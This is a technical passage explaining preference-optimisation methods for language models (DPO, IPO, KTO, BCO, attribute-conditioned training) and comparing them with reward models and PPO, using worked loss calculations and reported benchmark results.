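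### Direct preference optimization

Under the KL penalty, every reward has a best policy $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues work backwards from a policy to the reward that would make it the best one. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is easy to compute, because a language model gives a probability for any completion. The second contains $Z(x)$, the sum over every possible completion. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and for two completions of one prompt the second term cancels:

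$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right).$$

If the completions answered different prompts, $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$ would remain, and the developer would have to estimate both sums. DPO therefore depends more on shared prompts than a reward model does. To train, the developer replaces $\pi^*$ with the current policy and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability.

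Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made the chosen completion 7.4 times as likely as under the reference policy and the rejected one 0.37 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 2 and −1. Their difference is 3, so the probability is $\sigma(0.1 \times 3) = 0.57$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.57 = 0.55$. At the start of training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69.

Each training step makes the chosen completion more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is weighted by $\beta$ times the probability that the model gives to the wrong order, here 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.043. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

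The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward, but a value of 0 doesn't indicate how good a completion is. If the reference policy's completions of a prompt are all equally bad or all equally good, the best policy leaves their probabilities unchanged, and each gets an implicit reward of 0. So DPO doesn't remove the prompt-only shift.

A more practical weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen completion and −4 for the rejected one give the same loss as 2 and −1, but in the first case the policy has become less likely to write the chosen completion than it was before training. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that controlling the ratio between two completions doesn't keep the probability of either near its starting value. The lost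 probability goes to completions outside the dataset, which nobody has judged.

Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference policy. They suggest first training the reference policy to imitate the chosen completions if a developer reuses someone else's dataset and doesn't have the model that generated it. This brings the policy closer to the source of the data.

### When the labels are nearly unanimous

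If everyone prefers completion A to completion B, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward between them. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the policy makes B less likely, whatever the value of $\beta$, so $\beta$ no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model. Unanimous preferences are common in practice because most pairs have only one label.

Azar and colleagues pointed this out in 2023. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, they also argued that the separate reward model had been an important source of regularisation. A reward model trained for a short time assigns such a pair a finite difference in reward, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves in response. DPO has no such intermediate step.

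Their correction, usually called IPO, replaces the reward in the training objective with the chance that the policy's completion beats one from some fixed policy $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so even winning every comparison justifies only a limited amount of drift. For a preference pair, let $h$ be the log-ratio of the chosen completion minus that of the rejected one. The loss is

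$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

which pulls $h$ towards a fixed target and pushes it back if it overshoots. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5. If many people label the same pair and some of them disagree, their targets partly cancel. The table gives the value of $h$ at which each loss is lowest for one pair:

| Share of people choosing A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
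| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

A developer could also keep the DPO loss and use soft labels. Treating every label as 90% certain would hold $h$ at 22.

The evidence for the correction is weaker than the argument for it. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues demonstrated the overfitting in a synthetic bandit experiment, in which a learner chooses among a few fixed options. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* notes that IPO also shares DPO's other weakness, because its loss still involves only the ratio between two completions.

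Theorists still use IPO because its optimal policy has an explicit formula. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses that formula to separate the effect of the reference policy from the effect of how a developer samples the completions to compare.

### Kahneman-Tversky optimization

DPO and IPO both need pairs of completions. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training loss for single completions that people have labelled good or bad. It draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risky outcomes. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to some reference point, and they feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

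In Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), the outcome is the log-ratio $r = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of one completion. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, which is the average log-ratio of the completions that the policy now writes. The losses are

$$\text{good: } \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big], \qquad \text{bad: } \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big],$$

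where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are separate weights for desirable and undesirable completions. With $\beta = 0.1$, both weights at 1 and $z_0 = 1$, a good completion with a log-ratio of 2 has a loss of 0.475, and a bad one with a log-ratio of −1 has a loss of 0.45.

The reference point $z_0$ discourages crude changes to the policy. If the policy raises the probability of good completions but also moves far from the reference policy in general, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves. Computing $z_0$ properly would require fresh samples from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take a small batch of training examples, pair each prompt with another prompt's completion, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative result with zero. This estimate is biased, but removing the reference point entirely lowered accuracy by about 4 points on each of two reasoning benchmarks.

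The two weights deal with unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing them so that the good examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With ten bad examples for every good one, a developer would set $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. When avoiding harm matters most, as with toxicity, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones.

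KTO also handles apparent mistakes differently from DPO. Suppose a completion labelled good has a log-ratio 50 below the reference point. At $\beta = 0.1$, a logarithmic loss like DPO's pushes at 99% of its maximum, whereas KTO's push is proportional to $\sigma(-5)\,\sigma(5)$, which is under 3% of its maximum. KTO therefore mostly ignores the example, which helps if the label is wrong but stops the policy from learning if the label is right and the example is merely hard.

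KTO and DPO also treat split opinions differently. If 60% of the votes on a completion are "good" and 40% are "bad", KTO's average loss with equal weights is $0.6(1-s) + 0.4s = 0.6 - 0.2s$, where $s = \sigma(\beta(r-z_0))$. For a fixed reference point, this loss falls as $s$ rises, so it pushes the policy towards the majority's view without limit. For a pair with the same split, DPO's loss is lowest at a log-ratio difference of 4.

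Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage, because DPO's best policy can still favour the minority's answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, that happens only if the reference policy prefers the minority's answer by more than 58 to 1. The same is true of the best policy for a reward model. They also acknowledge that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### KTO's results against paired training

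Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using three public preference datasets. For KTO they split each pair and labelled the chosen completion good and the rejected one bad. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO did about equally well. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. Models trained with DPO but without supervised fine-tuning tended to ramble.

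A further experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and tested it on standard benchmarks. The table gives percentages of correct answers:

| Training | School mathematics | Hard reasoning | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO, both completions | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
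| KTO, one completion per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |

The last row matters most for deciding whether to collect pairs, because KTO still beat DPO on three of the four tests with half the completions removed. In another run, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and KTO still did better than DPO.

On a different dataset, KTO with one completion per prompt won 63.1% of comparisons against reference answers and DPO won 60.0%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so this result is much weaker.

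However, these labels all came from preference datasets. "Good" meant "better than another completion of the same prompt", and every prompt had one good and one bad completion before the researchers discarded any. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from users don't have this balance.

### Binary classifier optimization

In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) study what happens without that balance. Their method, BCO, trains the policy as a binary classifier whose logit is the implicit DPO reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

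They first show how this relates to DPO. Let $a$ be the hidden reward of the chosen completion and $b$ that of the rejected one. The classifier's loss on the two completions is always larger than the DPO loss on the pair:

$$-\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b) = \log\big(1 + e^{-(a-b)} + e^{-a} + e^{b}\big) > \log\big(1 + e^{-(a-b)}\big) = -\log\sigma(a-b).$$

In the DPO example above, $a = 0.2$ and $b = -0.1$, so the classifier's loss is 1.24 and the DPO loss is 0.55. The classifier's loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, so reducing it lowers that bound. Jung and colleagues conclude that training the classifier implicitly minimises the DPO loss, which slightly overstates the result, because the two losses can still have different minima.

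The terms $e^{-a} + e^{b}$ measure the mismatch. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the rewards rank the completions correctly, but the classifier's loss is still high because the bad completion has a positive logit. Subtracting 2 from both rewards reduces the sum of these terms from 2.8 to 0.7. BCO therefore subtracts a running estimate of the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad completions.

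BCO also corrects for differences in how often each kind of prompt gets a thumbs up. Suppose a chatbot writes well but codes badly, so 80% of votes on writing prompts are thumbs up but only 20% of votes on coding prompts are. With equal numbers of votes on each, BCO gives bad answers to writing prompts a weight of 80/20 = 4 and bad answers to coding prompts a weight of 20/80 = 0.25. Good and bad answers then have equal total weight within each kind of prompt. To estimate these weights for real prompts, Jung and colleagues trained a small classifier that predicts the vote from the prompt alone.

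These weights also make writing count four times as much as coding, although the chatbot needs more help with coding. Weighting the good answers instead would balance the labels and make coding count more than writing. Jung and colleagues tried this, and it gave the best result on one of three datasets but did worse than no balancing on another.

On ordinary preference data, where every prompt had both labels, BCO performed about as well as DPO. KTO gained only about half as much as DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contradicts Ethayarajh and colleagues' results. However, Jung and colleagues used one learning rate for all methods, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually needs a rate two to ten times as high as DPO's, so the comparison may understate KTO's performance.

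To imitate user votes, Jung and colleagues then took single completions from UltraFeedback and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and compared its answers with those of GPT-3.5:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier loss | 12.2% |
| With the midpoint correction | 13.8% |
| With balanced prompts | 14.8% |
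| With both (BCO) | 16.2% |

In a harsher test, most prompts from one task appeared only with good completions and most from another only with bad ones. Only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both labels. KTO and BCO without balancing made the policy worse than its starting point on the second task, while full BCO improved it. The labels again came from applying a cut-off to scores, so the test doesn't capture real users' habits, such as voting only when annoyed.

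### A case where the available labels decided the method

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks partly generated images for nudity and violence and repaints the offending region. To train the repainting model, the researchers had images that an automatic auditor had labelled safe or unsafe. DPO would have needed a better and a worse repair for every prompt, which meant paying people for comparisons or running an expensive judge, so they ruled it out and started with KTO.

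KTO didn't work. The model first learned to fill the region with uniform blue, and later versions smudged it. Dhoot and colleagues switched to BCO, and the final model learned to paint clothing over nudity. But they had also changed how they computed the reward and added stronger penalties for distorting the image. Early BCO runs had smudged the region too. The case shows how the labels ruled out DPO much more clearly than it shows that BCO is better than KTO.

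Their explanation of the difference between the losses is also partly backwards. They say BCO's loss keeps pushing on examples that the model already classifies confidently and correctly, but its gradient vanishes there. The gradient stays large on confident mistakes, where KTO's is small.

The blue patches show a limit of training on bad examples. An "unsafe" label rules out one image but doesn't specify what to paint instead. Dhoot and colleagues first trained the model on about 2,000 examples of acceptable repairs. When they skipped this stage, BCO training led to smudging and never recovered. Similarly, a language model that learns only which completions to avoid can shift probability to useless ones.

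### Setting attributes at generation time

A developer may not want to fix one balance of attributes for everyone. In attribute-conditioned training, each example pairs the prompt with labels such as "warmth 4, length 1", and the policy learns by ordinary supervised training to predict the completion from both. A user can then ask for a different combination of attributes without retraining.

Bad examples are useful here as well, because the policy learns from them what low-scoring completions look like. In principle, supervised training on labelled text learns the distribution of completions that have the requested attribute. Using a correct classifier's log-probability as the reward at $\beta = 1$ would give the same distribution if the reference policy matched the training data. One training run covers every setting, but the developer has no $\beta$ to lower for a stronger effect. A request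 for "good" returns a typical good completion from the data, and a request for a rare combination, such as very detailed and very short, may return nothing sensible.

Quark (2022) applies the idea in rounds. The policy writes completions, a scoring model sorts them into bands, and each band gets its own marker. The policy trains on the marked completions, then writes new ones when given the top band's marker. SteerLM (2023), from Nvidia, uses several attributes at once, including humour and toxicity. It trains a model on people's ratings to predict these attributes, uses that model to label more text, and trains the policy on the labelled text. Both methods avoid the usual reinforcement learning algorithms but still use a network that scores completions.

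Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a simple version with one marker for good completions and another for bad. DPO matched or beat it at every model size, though the difference was significant only for models with 13 billion or more parameters. Because the markers only distinguished good from bad, the test doesn't measure how well users can control several attributes.

### What a separate reward model still offers

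The methods differ in their labels and in what they must run during policy training:

| Method | Labels | Networks in policy training | Needs fresh completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | Usually pairs | Policy, reference, reward model, value network | Yes |
| DPO, IPO | Pairs | Policy, reference | No |
| KTO, BCO | Good or bad | Policy, reference | No |
| Attribute conditioning | Attribute values | Policy | Optional |

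The value network estimates, partway through a completion, how much reward the finished completion will earn. If all four networks have 8 billion parameters and each parameter takes two bytes, their weights alone take up 64 gigabytes, compared with 32 for DPO. DPO's data are also fixed, so a developer can compute the reference policy's probabilities once and store them. PPO is slow in large part because it generates completions during training, which DPO does not do.

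An advantage of a reward model is that it can score completions that nobody has labelled. Suppose that for some prompt the dataset contains a mediocre answer and a bad one. DPO can train the policy to prefer the mediocre answer. With PPO, the policy may generate a good answer, and the reward model may give it a high score based on what it learned from other prompts. But because the reward model also scores unlabelled answers, PPO can find ones that it scores too highly.

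In theory, training directly on preferences and training through a reward model lead to the same best policy if the policy can represent any distribution and the comparisons cover every completion. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) objects that using a reward model separates reward estimation from policy training and adds a reinforcement learning stage. In practice, datasets cover only a few completions of each prompt, so the result depends heavily on how training generalises to the others. DPO relies on the policy itself to generalise, while PPO relies on the reward model.

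A developer can reuse a reward model to train later policies, run best-of-n sampling and label new pairs. Labelling new pairs combines a reward model with direct training, as in Viswanathan and colleagues' baselines, which used a reward model without reinforcement learning. DPO's implicit reward can also score new text, but this requires running both the policy and the reference policy.

Experiments have not settled which route works better. Rafailov and colleagues tested models with up to 6 billion parameters and reported that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites later work by Xu and colleagues (2024) and Ivison and colleagues (2024) as showing that training with a reward model can outperform DPO when developers tune PPO properly. Some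 of DPO's early advantage may therefore have come from poorly tuned PPO, though the need for careful tuning is itself a drawback.

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a version of PPO that generated no new completions and replaced the learned reward with +1 for chosen completions and −1 for rejected ones. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama. This suggests that training on a fixed dataset doesn't require finely graded rewards, at least for smaller models. The experiment doesn't measure what a reward model adds when the policy keeps generating new completions, which is where it should help most.

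*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious about DPO. It reports that practitioners typically reserve DPO for clean data and models that are already well trained, and it names sensitivity to wrong labels as the main barrier to replacing PPO on large, noisy datasets. Geng and colleagues' results partly conflict with this account. DPO worked well on their pairs from two small models even though GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of the labels, but their policy had already been through earlier training, and they did not test PPO on the same labels.
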